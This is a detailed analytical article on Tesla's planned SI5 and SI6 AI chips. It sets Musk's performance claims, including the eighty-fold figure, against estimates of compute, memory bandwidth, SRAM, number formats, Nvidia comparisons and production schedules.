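Alvarez puts SI5's power consumption at up to 800 watts under heavy load and says Tesla is trying to get it close to 250 watts in optimised conditions. He puts SI4 at 160 to 200 watts and HW3 at about 100. The HW3 figure matches the consumption of the whole two-chip computer, so the SI4 figure is probably for the whole computer too.

With five times the compute of that computer, one SI5 chip drawing 800 watts would do at most a quarter more work per watt than SI4. At 250 watts, it would do about three to four times as much work per watt as SI4 if it still ran at full speed. But chips usually run more slowly on less power, and Tesla hasn't said how fast SI5 would be at 250 watts.

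The same uncertainty affects Musk's comparisons with Nvidia. On the October call he predicted that SI5 would do two or three times as much work per watt as any rival, and perhaps ten times as much per dollar. He added that Tesla first had to get the chip made and wasn't about to replace Nvidia's hardware. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he again gave two to three times the performance per watt, this time in self-driving cars and Optimus, at around 10% of the cost. Tesla had samples by then, but the ratios hadn't changed, which suggests that they were still design targets.

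Alvarez reports that Musk also expects one SI5 to match Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, for inference, and two to approach the newer B100 and B200. Nvidia specifies about 2,000 TOPS with 8-bit numbers for the H100, at up to 700 watts. This is close to the 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS reported for SI5 and far below the estimate of 8,640 to 23,040. If that estimate were right, SI5 would have the arithmetic speed of 4 to 12 H100s, and Musk would probably have compared it with more than one.

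On these figures, if SI5 draws 250 watts, it would do roughly three times as much arithmetic per watt as the H100, but at 800 watts it would do about the same amount. Musk's claim therefore depends on the lower power figure. His comparison also leaves out memory bandwidth. The H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second, three to four times as much as SI5 probably will, so the H100 would be faster at running a large network for a single user. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is already shipping, and with 8-bit numbers it runs at seven to nine times SI5's reported speed.

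The claim about cost is the hardest to check. It probably compares Nvidia's selling price, which includes a profit, with Tesla's production cost. In the All-In talk, Musk said the AI chips for one Optimus might cost $5,000 or $6,000, or even more. Ten times that would be $50,000 to $60,000 for equivalent Nvidia hardware. The estimate also predates the recent rise in memory prices. Higher memory prices had doubled the cost of making SI4 by November 2026, according to 박, and each SI5 chip needs six times as much memory.

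## What is known of SI6's design

Tesla has not published a specification for SI6. Most of the available information comes from Musk's posts on X between November 2025 and October 2026, and the roadmap slide adds the package type. The table separates the details given in these sources from those that can only be inferred.

| Feature | Current plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About twice SI5 | Stated by Musk |
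| Size | Half a reticle, roughly 430 square millimetres | Half reticle stated by Musk, area inferred |
| Main memory | 144 GB of LPDDR6 | Stated by Musk |
| Main memory bandwidth | About 1,370 to 1,840 GB per second | Inferred |
| Share of SRAM | About half of the accelerators | Stated by Musk, meaning unclear |
| Amount of SRAM | 1 GB at most | Inferred |
| Package | Multi-chip module | Reported from the slide |
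| Power and number format | Unknown | No statement |

### The doubling over SI5

On 4 November 2025, Musk wrote that SI6 would come from the same factories as SI5 but "achieve roughly 2X performance", according to 3DTested's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made*. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's AI Hardware Push* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he thought one SI6 chip could potentially match two SI5 chips within the same half reticle and on the same process node. By April his wording was firmer, although Tesla had no SI6 chip to test. He promised "a true doubling of performance" in a post read aloud in the YouTube video *Tesla Just Finished AI5 Chip*.

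Musk didn't define performance in any of these statements. Matching two chips is also slightly easier than doubling the speed of one, because two chips that share a network lose time exchanging data. If they lose a tenth of their combined speed, a chip 1.8 times as fast as SI5 can match them.

A denser process can explain little of the gain. Musk specified the same node, which rules it out, and Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that Samsung's version of SI5 is already at 2 nm. TSMC's version is at 3 nm, which leaves some room for higher density, but TSMC puts the density gain from its own 3 nm generation to its 2 nm one at only about 15%.

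Tesla could also make better use of the same area. In the April post, Musk said his team had made several design concessions to finish SI5 quickly, and that SI6 would address them. He didn't list the concessions, but he mentioned SI6's faster memory in the same sentence, so SI5's memory was probably one of them. The layout may be another. If multipliers fill a fifth of SI5, for example, Tesla could double their number by freeing another fifth of the chip. Changing the number format would be easier still. If Musk's figure for SI5 refers to 8-bit numbers and his figure for SI6 to 4-bit ones, the same multipliers could provide the whole doubling.

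More arithmetic on the same node normally takes more power. At the same energy per operation, SI6 would draw 500 watts, compared with 250 for SI5, which is a lot for a robot that runs on a battery. Tesla would have to save energy elsewhere, for instance by moving less data in and out of the chip.

Musk's plan to release a new chip every nine months suggests that SI6 will resemble SI5. 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals roadmap with nine-month cadence for new AI processor releases* argues that this pace is realistic only if each chip reuses most of its predecessor's design. Engineers could then add computing units and adjust the SRAM, but not switch to a new type of memory. SI6 does use a new type of memory, so either this change is easier than 3DTested assumes, or nine months is too short to make it.

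### Main memory

SI6's main memory is LPDDR6, the next generation of the phone memory planned for SI5. 박 (2026) notes in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that this kind of memory also suits robots and cars because they run on batteries. Musk cut the planned amount from 216 GB to 144 GB, which is still 9 to 12 times what Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone has. The roadmap's factor of nine for memory assumes 16 GB for one SI4 chip, a figure Musk gave on an earnings call in April, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026).

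Musk said that the cut would leave SI6's bandwidth as planned. This is possible because bandwidth depends on the number of data lines and the speed of each line, whereas capacity depends on how much each memory package holds. If SI6 has 12 packages, like the SI5 sample, Tesla only has to replace 18 GB packages with 12 GB ones. 박 points out that Musk predicted little effect on Optimus while the chip was still being designed, and that Tesla can't confirm this until it produces the chip and the robot.

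Nobody has published a bandwidth for SI6, but the LPDDR6 standard allows an estimate. Each line carries 10.7 to 14.4 billion bits per second, compared with 8.5 to 9.6 billion for SI5's probable memory. The standard also widens each channel, a group of lines that works as a unit, from 16 lines to 24. With 12 packages of four channels each, SI6 would have 1,152 lines. A ninth of the traffic doesn't carry ordinary data, so the chip could read about 1,370 to 1,840 GB of data per second.

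That would be between one and a half times and a little over twice the estimate for SI5. Faster main memory could therefore provide much of the promised doubling for networks that spend most of their time waiting for data, even without more multipliers. The SI6 estimate assumes that Tesla keeps SI5's arrangement of packages, which it hasn't confirmed.

### SRAM and the accelerators

Tesla calls its neural-network accelerators TRIP. In the April post, as the video's presenter reads it, Musk wrote that SI6 and its successor SI6.5 have "about half of the trip AI computation accelerators dedicated to" SRAM. He added that any calculation in SRAM therefore gets about ten times the effective bandwidth of main memory.

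Other reports changed the wording in ways that the text read aloud does not support. IT之家 reports that nearly half of the accelerators are paired with SRAM, which would leave the others without any. Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* refers to a "halving" of the accelerators, which suggests that SI6 will have fewer of them.

Musk most likely meant that SRAM takes up about half of the accelerators' area. Every accelerator in HW3 and SI4 already combines multipliers with 32 MB of SRAM, and an accelerator without SRAM would have to wait for main memory at every step. He didn't say how much of the accelerators' area SRAM takes up in SI5, so its large share may not be new in SI6.

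The two kinds of memory work together in a repeating cycle:

1. The chip keeps the whole network in main memory.
2. It copies the parameters for the next part of the network into SRAM.
3. The accelerators read the parameters and the input data from SRAM, do the arithmetic and write the results back.
4. The chip loads the parameters for the following part, ideally while the accelerators are still busy with the current one.

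SRAM is faster mainly because it has far more connections. Main memory sits in separate packages, and all its data must pass through the 1,152 or so lines at the edge of the chip. SRAM consists of many small blocks beside the multipliers, and the accelerators can read from many blocks at once over thousands of short wires. In HW3, each accelerator could read 384 bytes from its SRAM per clock cycle, or 768 GB per second. Together, the chip's two accelerators could read from SRAM more than 20 times as fast as from main memory, so Musk's factor of ten for SI6 is plausible.

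SRAM holds little data for its size, however, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor, which holds electric charge. TSMC's 2 nm process fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre. If Samsung's process is similar and SI6's accelerators filled the entire chip, SRAM covering half of that area would hold about 1 GB. The real amount must be smaller, because the chip also needs room for processor cores and memory connections.

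The tenfold bandwidth therefore applies only to small networks or small parts of large ones. With 4-bit parameters, the 1-billion-parameter model behind Reality View would need 0.5 GB, which might fit in SRAM. Tesla's 10-billion-parameter driving network would need 5 GB, so most of it would still have to come from main memory, as on SI4. Even if half of the data came from SRAM at ten times the speed, reading all of it would be only 1.8 times as fast.

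Designers of chips for language models face the same problem. A language model has to read its parameters again for each word or piece of a word it generates, and HotHardware explains that extra computing power doesn't help here because bandwidth limits the speed. The startups Groq and d-Matrix responded by building chips with very large SRAM. But a model also has to store intermediate results for all the text so far. The technical blogger manishklach estimates that these take up more than 60 to 80 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model with a very long text. SI6 could hold that much in its 144 GB of main memory, but not in SRAM.

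SRAM also takes up area that could hold multipliers. If the chip's size and process node stay the same, giving a larger share of the area to SRAM makes it harder to double the peak arithmetic rate but easier to keep the existing multipliers in use. The doubling Musk claims is therefore more likely to describe how fast SI6 runs Tesla's networks than how many TOPS it has.

### Packaging and stacked memory

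Based on the slide, 快科技 reports that SI6 will keep SI5's multi-chip module. This probably means one processor and its memory on an organic base (resin-based, like an ordinary circuit board), as in the SI5 sample, since Musk describes a single chip of half a reticle. 快科技 considers the choice sensible because Tesla can use its experience with SI5 and keep packaging costs reasonable.

The main alternative is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which data-centre chips such as Nvidia's use. HBM consists of stacked memory chips linked by vertical connections. One stack of the current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines and can deliver about 2,000 GB per second, more than the estimate for all of SI6's main memory. Four 36 GB stacks would match SI6's 144 GB and provide at least four times the bandwidth.

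Musk hasn't explained why SI6 won't use HBM, but cost and supply are likely reasons. HBM's connections are too fine for an ordinary organic base, so manufacturers usually place a layer of silicon under the processor and the memory stacks. HBM also takes about four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, according to the founder of SemiAnalysis in Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026). Tesla has already cut the amount of cheaper memory in SI6 by a third to get enough of it for Optimus. Heat is another concern, because HBM sits right next to the processor and a robot has little room for cooling.

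快科技 reports that many carmakers are nevertheless considering HBM for their next computers. They may find the extra bandwidth worth the price in a car. Tesla plans to build robots in very large numbers, so it has more reason to save money on each chip.

### SI6.5

SI6.5 is a revision of SI6 that Musk announced in the April post. TSMC will make it in Arizona with its own 2 nm process, whereas Samsung makes SI6 in Texas. Musk said SI6.5 would further improve performance, but he didn't say by how much or which circuits would change. It seems to be a refinement of SI6 rather than a new architecture, because it is divided between computing circuits and SRAM in the same way.

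SI6.5 may also replace an earlier plan. In November 2025 Musk said that both Samsung and TSMC would make SI6, in slightly different physical versions that ran the same software. Since a design has to be adapted to each factory, Tesla may have decided to use the extra time before the TSMC version to improve the chip. The accounts of the November 2026 slide leave SI6.5 out, so it is unclear whether Tesla still plans to make it.

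### Dojo 3

Dojo 3 was once supposed to be almost the same chip as SI6. Tom's Hardware reports that on an earnings call in July 2025, Musk said Tesla wanted to find a single design for both, with two chips in a car or an Optimus and perhaps 5 to 12 on a server board. Sharing a design would have saved Tesla the cost of developing a second one and let its engineers use the same software tools for both purposes.

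SI6 and Dojo 3 have different hardware on the roadmap. ServerNews describes Dojo 3 as a set of chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one processor, with stacks of HBM. Tesla will place some pieces side by side and stack others. The two chips could still share an instruction set, the basic commands that software uses, or even some computing chiplets. But HBM and LPDDR6 need different connecting circuits, so one piece of silicon couldn't easily support both.

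Dojo 3 also departs from the first Dojo, which relied on SRAM, with about 440 MB for each D1 processor. According to TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, D1 had extremely fast links to neighbouring chips but no interface for external memory, while competing chips had less on-chip memory and fast connections to HBM. A large network therefore had to be spread over many D1 processors. Each group of 25 processors produced up to 15,000 watts of heat and required liquid cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*.

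HBM lets each processor work on far more data before it has to use another processor's memory, which helps in training. Cost matters less in a data centre than in a robot, because a data centre needs fewer chips and runs them all day. ServerNews also expects at least some versions of Dojo 3 to withstand radiation in space.

### Musk's claims of a record

On 9 June 2026, Musk wrote that design reviews for SI6 were going well and that the chip might set a record per wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Liang (2026), in *Elon Musk aims for record maximum usable compute per wafer*, and IT之家 describe this as a record for usable compute, while BASENOR's *Tesla AI6 Chip Could Set Record for Intelligence Per Wafer* (2026), which cites the post directly, has "usable intelligence". Only the compute claim could be tested, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

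Compute per wafer is the number of chips on a wafer, multiplied by the yield (the share that work) and by the compute of each chip. Small chips have an advantage. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 132 chips of SI6's size, or about 60 of twice that size. If the wafer has one defect per 10 square centimetres and any defect ruins a chip, about 86 of the small chips would work, but only about 25 of the large ones. Even if each large chip is twice as fast, the wafer with small chips would provide about 70% more usable compute.

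SI6 could therefore hold the record without being the fastest chip. The measure would show how much computing power Tesla gets from its share of a factory's output, which matters to a company that wants chips for millions of robots. The measure excludes power consumption and the cost of memory. Musk also can't know the yield yet, because no factory has made the chip.

Musk went further on Tesla's earnings call in July, where he said that SI6 would be the most powerful chip in the world for edge computing and that he would gladly shake the hand of anyone who made a better one (Jin, 2026, *«Если кто-то сможет создать чип лучше, я с удовольствием пожму ему руку»*). Edge computing takes place inside devices such as cars, robots and phones, so the claim doesn't cover Nvidia's data-centre chips.

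Musk's prediction is about SI6's rank, which depends partly on what competitors sell when the chip arrives. SI6 could be first by 5% or by a factor of five. The ranking could also change with the measure, since a robot maker may care most about work per watt and a carmaker about work per dollar. Musk named neither a measure nor a competitor, so his claim doesn't show how fast SI6 will be.

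## What the factor of eighty can mean

The factor of 80 could describe SI6's peak arithmetic rate, its speed on the operations that SI4 handles worst, or its speed on a whole neural network. Going by Musk's other figures, SI6 should have 16 to 20 times SI4's peak rate and might run a few operations 80 times as fast. A whole network would probably run 20 to 30 times as fast, or only about 7 times as fast if memory limits its speed.

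Tesla hasn't said which of these it means. The phrase "80X more compute performance" in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* suggests the peak rate, but that meaning is the hardest to reconcile with everything else Musk has said.

### One chip or two

The slide's memory factors, 9 for SI6 and 6 for SI5, are relative to one SI4 chip. Measuring speed against two chips on the same slide would be odd, so the calculations here use one SI4 chip as the baseline.

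If the slide measured speed against the two-chip computer, SI6 would have to be 160 times as fast as one SI4 chip. Musk expects SI6 to be twice as fast as SI5, so SI5 would have to be 80 times as fast as one SI4 chip, but he has never claimed more than 50 times.

Someone comparing a new robot or car with a current Tesla would need to compare the whole computers. If a single SI6 replaced both SI4 chips, a factor of 80 per chip would shrink to 40. IT之家 reports that SI5 is five times as powerful as two SI4 chips, so if SI6 doubled SI5's power, one SI6 would be ten times as powerful as the computer in today's cars. If Tesla again installs two chips, the ratio between the computers is the same as between the chips.

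### Raw compute

Tom's Hardware took the slide's eighty-fold figure as a gain in raw compute and, as 快科技 reports, multiplied the estimate of 216 to 576 TOPS for one SI4 chip by 80. That gives 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS for SI6.

Another estimate starts from SI5, which TrendForce puts at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS. If SI6 doubles that, it would have 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS. The commonly quoted 500 TOPS for the SI4 computer most plausibly means 250 per chip, in which case SI6 would have 16 to 20 times the raw compute of one SI4 chip. 凤凰网科技, reporting on the December shareholder meeting, puts SI5's computing power an order of magnitude above SI4's, so a doubling would similarly bring SI6 to about 20 times SI4's.

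The two estimates for SI6 differ by a factor of between 3.5 and 11.5. Most of the gap comes from the fivefold gain that Musk attributes to optimised silicon, which Tom's Hardware included even though it adds no TOPS. Without that gain, the Tom's Hardware range falls to 3,456 to 9,216 TOPS, which contains the other estimate of 4,000 to 5,000. The range is still wide because of the uncertainty about SI4.

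The size of the chip also supports the lower estimate. Nvidia's Rubin consists mainly of two pieces of silicon, each close to the reticle limit. SI6 will take up half a reticle, so it will have about a quarter of Rubin's area. A quarter of Rubin's peak speed is about 4,400 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and 12,500 TOPS with 4-bit numbers.

SI6 would therefore reach 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS with 8-bit numbers if Tesla packed arithmetic units about as densely as Nvidia does in Rubin. It would need four times Rubin's density to reach 17,280 TOPS, and more than ten times to reach 46,080. Even with 4-bit numbers, reaching 46,080 TOPS would take 3.7 times Rubin's density.

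Tesla can leave out circuits that Nvidia needs for other customers, and its process is a generation newer. But a newer generation now adds little density, and SRAM will take up about half of SI6's accelerators. A speed of 17,280 TOPS with 4-bit numbers would be remarkable, and 46,080 TOPS in either format is not credible for a chip of this size.

### Number formats

A change of number format could explain part of the factor of 80. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16, so in theory four times as many 4-bit multipliers fit in the same space. In practice, designers usually get about twice the speed, because the connections that bring in the numbers can carry only twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones.

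A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. According to Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed in training, from 17.5 to 35 POPS, and almost triples it in inference, to 50 POPS. Nvidia attributes the higher inference figure to hardware that compresses data while the chip is running.

If Tesla compares SI6 using 4-bit numbers with SI4 using 8-bit ones, the multiple rises by a similar factor. The table shows the result for the two best-supported estimates of SI4's speed. The lower estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's description of the hardware.

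| SI6's speed | Multiple if SI4 has 122 TOPS | Multiple if SI4 has 250 TOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS (twice SI5's reported speed) | 33 to 41 | 16 to 20 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 TOPS (if 4-bit numbers double it again) | 66 to 82 | 32 to 40 |

In one of the four cases, SI6 could have 80 times SI4's raw compute. This would require about 9,700 TOPS, which is physically plausible because a quarter of Rubin provides 12,500 TOPS with 4-bit numbers.

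This case depends on SI4 having only 122 TOPS and on SI5's reported speed being for 8-bit numbers. SI5 would then have 16 to 20 times SI4's raw compute in the same format, about twice the 8 to 10 times that Musk claims. If SI5's reported speed is for 4-bit numbers, the second row of the table doesn't apply, and SI6's multiple is at most 41. So a raw gain of 80 is possible only if Musk has been understating SI5's compute.

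Tesla would also get the full gain only on layers that work as well with 4 bits as with 8.

### Nvidia's thousand-fold gain

Nvidia has broken down a similar multiple for its own chips. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed that the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip had risen about a thousand-fold in ten years, from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to about 4,000 trillion on the H100 of 2022. Dally divided the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000.

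| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |

Number formats contributed the most, and better manufacturing was one of the smallest contributors. Instructions that each perform many operations also contributed a lot, because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, whatever the instruction does. An instruction that multiplies two blocks of numbers spreads that energy over many operations.

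A user can use the breakdown to exclude gains that don't apply to their work. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only on networks whose parameters include zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. On other networks, its peak is about 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion with 16-bit ones. A user who needs 16-bit numbers and has no zeros to skip gains a factor of about 250 over the K20X, a quarter of the headline figure.

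Tesla's factor of 80 could depend on similar conditions, but Musk has broken down only SI5's part of it, not the further doubling in SI6.

### Favourable operations

Musk's own figures give exactly 80 if SI6 doubles SI5's best case:

8 (computing power) × 5 (optimised silicon) × 2 (SI6 over SI5) = 80

This is an inference from statements Musk made at different times, and neither he nor Tesla has explained the slide this way. The eighty-fold gain would then apply to operations such as softmax, for which SI5 has special circuits. The factor of 40 was similarly limited, since Tom's Hardware reported that Musk claimed it only for "certain scenarios".

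According to an automatic summary on the website Summify of an interview in which Musk singled out softmax, SI5 has eight times SI4's nominal computing power and five times its memory bandwidth. This factor of 5 is separate from the one for optimised silicon, though the two are easy to confuse.

These two gains also multiply to 40, but no program could run 40 times as fast from them alone. Suppose SI4 spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory. SI5 would cut the arithmetic to 0.5/8 of the original total time and the waiting to 0.5/5, which add up to 0.1625, so the program would run 6.2 times as fast. Any other split would also give a gain between 5 and 8. A factor of 40 needs a separate gain from better circuits, which the summary also mentions.

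There is some evidence against the best-case interpretation:

- The reported wording, "compute performance", has no qualification. A roadmap that compares chips in this way normally refers to their general speed. The wording is weak evidence, though, because headlines about SI5 had already dropped Musk's "by some metrics".
- Musk promised a doubling of SI6's performance in general. If Tesla doubles the multipliers but keeps SI5's softmax circuits, softmax itself might run no faster than on SI5, and its gain over SI4 would stay at 40.
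- The calculation works only with Musk's older figures. Doubling the best case of 50 for SI5 that EconoTimes reported in December gives 100. The slide's memory figures, by contrast, reflect his changes of October 2026.

The mismatch with the newer figures may only mean that Tesla kept using a familiar number. EconoTimes published the factor of 50 four weeks after the slide became public and didn't say when Musk first gave it.

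The 80 is still most likely a best-case figure for favourable operations. This reading doesn't require an unannounced change of number format, and SI5's multiple on the same slide is 40, a figure that Musk qualified.

### The speed of a whole network

Amdahl's law gives the gain for a whole network on SI6, as it did for SI5. Let p be the share of SI4's running time that goes to operations which SI6 does 80 times as fast. If SI6 does everything else 16 times as fast, from an eightfold gain in SI5 and a doubling in SI6, the gain for the whole network is:

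speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/16 + p/80)

Suppose a network takes 100 milliseconds on SI4 and spends 20% of that time on favourable operations. SI6 runs these operations 80 times as fast, in 0.25 milliseconds, and the rest 16 times as fast, in 5 milliseconds. The total is 5.25 milliseconds, so the network runs about 19 times as fast. If favourable operations take 50% of the time on SI4, SI6 needs 0.625 + 3.125 = 3.75 milliseconds, and the network runs about 27 times as fast.

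| Share of SI4's time on favourable operations | Gain for the whole network |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16 |
| 20% | 19 |
| 50% | 27 |
| 75% | 40 |
| 90% | 57 |
| 100% | 80 |

The gain stays low because the ordinary operations soon take up nearly all the time. In the example with a share of 20%, they take 95% of the running time on SI6, so making softmax infinitely fast would raise the gain only from 19 to 20. Even half of the advertised gain requires SI4 to spend three-quarters of its time on favourable operations.

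The result depends more on the gain for ordinary operations. If that gain is 20-fold, based on Musk's more recent figure for SI5, the network runs about 24 times as fast with a share of 20% and 32 times as fast with a share of 50%, both still well below 80.

Tesla could reach a higher figure by counting software improvements. If SI6 were 20 times as fast as SI4 and ran a network that needed a quarter of the arithmetic, the network would finish 80 times as quickly. But much of the software improvement would probably help SI4 too, so a comparison of the hardware has to use the same network and software version on both chips.

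### When memory sets the pace

The formula leaves out the time that the accelerators spend waiting for main memory, which extra multipliers don't shorten. For example, a network with 10 billion one-byte parameters, about the size of Tesla's driving network, would take SI4 about 45 milliseconds to read from memory for each pass. If SI6 reads about 1,600 GB per second, the middle of the range estimated from its memory type, it would need 6.25 milliseconds, which would limit the gain to about sevenfold.

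If the network uses each parameter only once per pass, the arithmetic takes far less time than reading the parameters. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through 10 billion parameters takes 20 billion operations. A chip with 250 TOPS finishes them in 0.08 milliseconds, and one with 5,000 TOPS in 0.004 milliseconds. The chip can calculate while it reads, so the slower of the two determines how long the pass takes.

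The balance changes if the network uses each parameter many times after reading it. The table compares SI4, at 250 TOPS, with two versions of SI6 that have the same memory, one at 5,000 TOPS (20 times SI4) and the other at 20,000 TOPS (80 times SI4).

| Uses of each parameter per pass | Time on SI4 (ms) | Gain with 5,000 TOPS | Gain with 20,000 TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 45 | 7 | 7 |
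| 1,000 | 80 | 13 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 20 | 80 |

If SI6 uses each parameter up to 1,000 times per read from memory, it runs equally fast with 20 or 80 times SI4's raw compute, because either version finishes the arithmetic early and waits for memory. The extra compute helps only when each parameter is used in thousands of operations per read.

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a network's speed depends on its task. Peake describes the difference for language models in *AI Chip Architectures*. When a model writes an answer, memory limits its speed because it produces only one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each parameter for many of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

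Data centres reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so each read of the parameters serves all of them. A robot planning its next movement can't do this because it has no other users. It could still use speculative decoding, which Peake also mentions, where the system guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. If four guesses were right on average, each read of the parameters would produce about four times as many tokens. But SI4 could use the same technique, so the ratio between the two chips' speeds would stay about the same.

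A driving network probably suits SI6 better, because it can apply the same parameters to many patches of each camera image. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the network uses each parameter, so its place in the table is uncertain.

Number formats also affect the memory limit. If SI6 stored each parameter in 4 bits and SI4 kept using 8, SI6 would read 5 GB per pass and the gain would rise from 7 to 14. If both chips used 4 bits, the gain would still be 7. SRAM would add little for a network of this size.

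### Comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

How SI6 compares with Rubin depends on which estimate for SI6 is right and which number format it refers to.

| Estimate for SI6 | If it refers to 8-bit numbers | If it refers to 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS | 1.0 to 2.6 times Rubin | 0.35 to 0.92 times Rubin |
| 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS | 0.23 to 0.29 times Rubin | 0.08 to 0.10 times Rubin |

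By the lower estimate, which is better supported, SI6 has at most about a quarter of Rubin's speed, which would be respectable for a chip with a quarter of the silicon. But Rubin is already shipping, while SI6 is still a design. Peake lists Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, for 2027, with four pieces of silicon and 100 POPS with 4-bit numbers. By the time Tesla has SI6 chips to install, Nvidia's leading product will probably be at least twice as fast as the one in the table.

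Rubin also uses much more power than a robot could supply. Peake puts a rack of Rubin Ultra chips, with 576 pieces of silicon, at 600 kilowatts, or a little over 1,000 watts per piece, including the rack's other equipment. At that rate, a Rubin with two pieces would need about 2,100 watts. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which such a chip would drain in little more than an hour even if the robot stood still.

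If SI6 drew 500 watts and reached 5,000 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, it would do 10 TOPS per watt, compared with about 8 for Rubin. At the same power, the upper estimate of 46,080 TOPS would mean 92 TOPS per watt, eleven times Rubin's efficiency in that format. Even in his most ambitious comparisons, Musk credits SI5 with only two or three times as much work per watt as its rivals, which is another reason to doubt the upper estimate.

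Comparing peak speeds is even less useful because the chips have different purposes. Nvidia designed Rubin to train networks as well as run them, and to serve many users at once. Nvidia specifies 288 GB of stacked memory with a bandwidth of about 22,000 GB per second, which is 12 to 16 times SI6's estimated bandwidth. Rubin would therefore run the illustrative network of 10 billion parameters, each used once per pass, 12 to 16 times as fast as SI6, on any estimate of the two chips' arithmetic speed. SI6 only has to run the networks of one robot or car fast enough for the machine to react, at a price and power draw low enough for Tesla to put it in every machine.

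### Disclosures that would settle the question

Tesla could show what the factor of 80 means by publishing a few numbers for SI4 and SI6:

- **Peak speed in the same number format.** If SI6's TOPS figure is about 80 times SI4's, the multiple refers to raw compute. A ratio of 16 to 20 would rule that out. If the ratio is 80 only between different formats, the change of format accounts for part of the gain.
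- **Times for single operations and whole networks.** If softmax runs 80 times as fast and the driving network 25 times, the slide gives a best case. Tesla would have to name the software version, use it on both chips and check that the network makes no more mistakes on SI6.
- **Memory bandwidth.** This would set an upper limit on the gain for networks that use each parameter only a few times.
- **Power during the test.** Peake gives an example of how much this can matter. Google's first TPU, a chip for neural networks, did 29 times as much inference work as an ordinary processor, but was 80 times as energy-efficient.

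SI5 could provide an answer sooner. The factor of 80 is probably twice SI5's 40, so whatever explains the 40 should explain most of the 80. Tesla already has SI5 samples and could time the same network on SI4 and SI5. Once it sells products with SI5, independent analysts could open one, photograph the circuits under a microscope and estimate the number of multipliers. That number and the clock speed would show whether SI5's raw compute is closer to 10 or 40 times SI4's.

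## When SI6 would be made, and by whom

Tesla has not announced when it will produce SI6. Musk's statements and the history of SI5 point to volume production in 2028, at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, if Tesla finishes the design by about mid-2027. Musk hoped to finish it in December 2026. Two accounts of the shareholder meeting on 3 December, by 凤凰网科技 and Modern Robotics & A.I., give a date for SI5 but none for SI6.

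### Stages of production

A chip goes through several stages, and reports that give a single date for SI6 often don't say which stage they mean.

1. **Design review.** Engineers check parts of the unfinished design for errors and decide whether the work can continue. A chip usually has many such reviews.
2. **Tape-out.** The finished design goes to the factory.
3. **Samples.** The first chips arrive some months later, because a wafer at an advanced node goes through more than a thousand steps. If they have serious faults, the designers correct them and tape out again.
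4. **Volume production.** This starts once enough of the chips work and the customer has approved them.
5. **Use in a product.** The customer builds a computer around the chip, tests it and installs it.

| Stage | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Close to tape-out in November 2025 (Musk) | Work starting in November 2025, reviews going well in June 2026 (Musk) |
| Tape-out | April 2026, with Samsung's version reported in July | December 2026, as Musk hoped earlier in the year |
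| Samples | Musk showed one in April 2026 | None |
| Volume production | Around the second quarter of 2027 (Musk, December 2026) | Mid-2028 (Musk, November 2025) or second half of 2028 (IT之家, June 2026) |
| Use in a product | Optimus and training clusters first | 2029 to 2030 (Tom's Hardware, November 2026), if the date refers to products |

Musk announced SI5's tape-out in April and showed a sample at the same time, but a factory needs months to turn a design into a chip. The factory probably had the design by about January, unless the part in the photograph was an early version or a dummy. A January tape-out would mean that SI5 takes 15 to 17 months to go from tape-out to volume production, rather than the 12 to 14 that the announcements suggest.

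The table applies both intervals to SI6.

| SI6 tape-out | Volume production after 12 to 14 months | Volume production after 15 to 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2027 to February 2028 | March to May 2028 |
| June 2027 | June to August 2028 | September to November 2028 |
| December 2027 | December 2028 to February 2029 | March to May 2029 |

No report of an SI6 tape-out had appeared by early December 2026. A tape-out that month would come only eight months after SI5's and five months after the reports about Samsung's version. That may be possible, since SI6 keeps SI5's size and process node, but Musk was still writing about design reviews in June.

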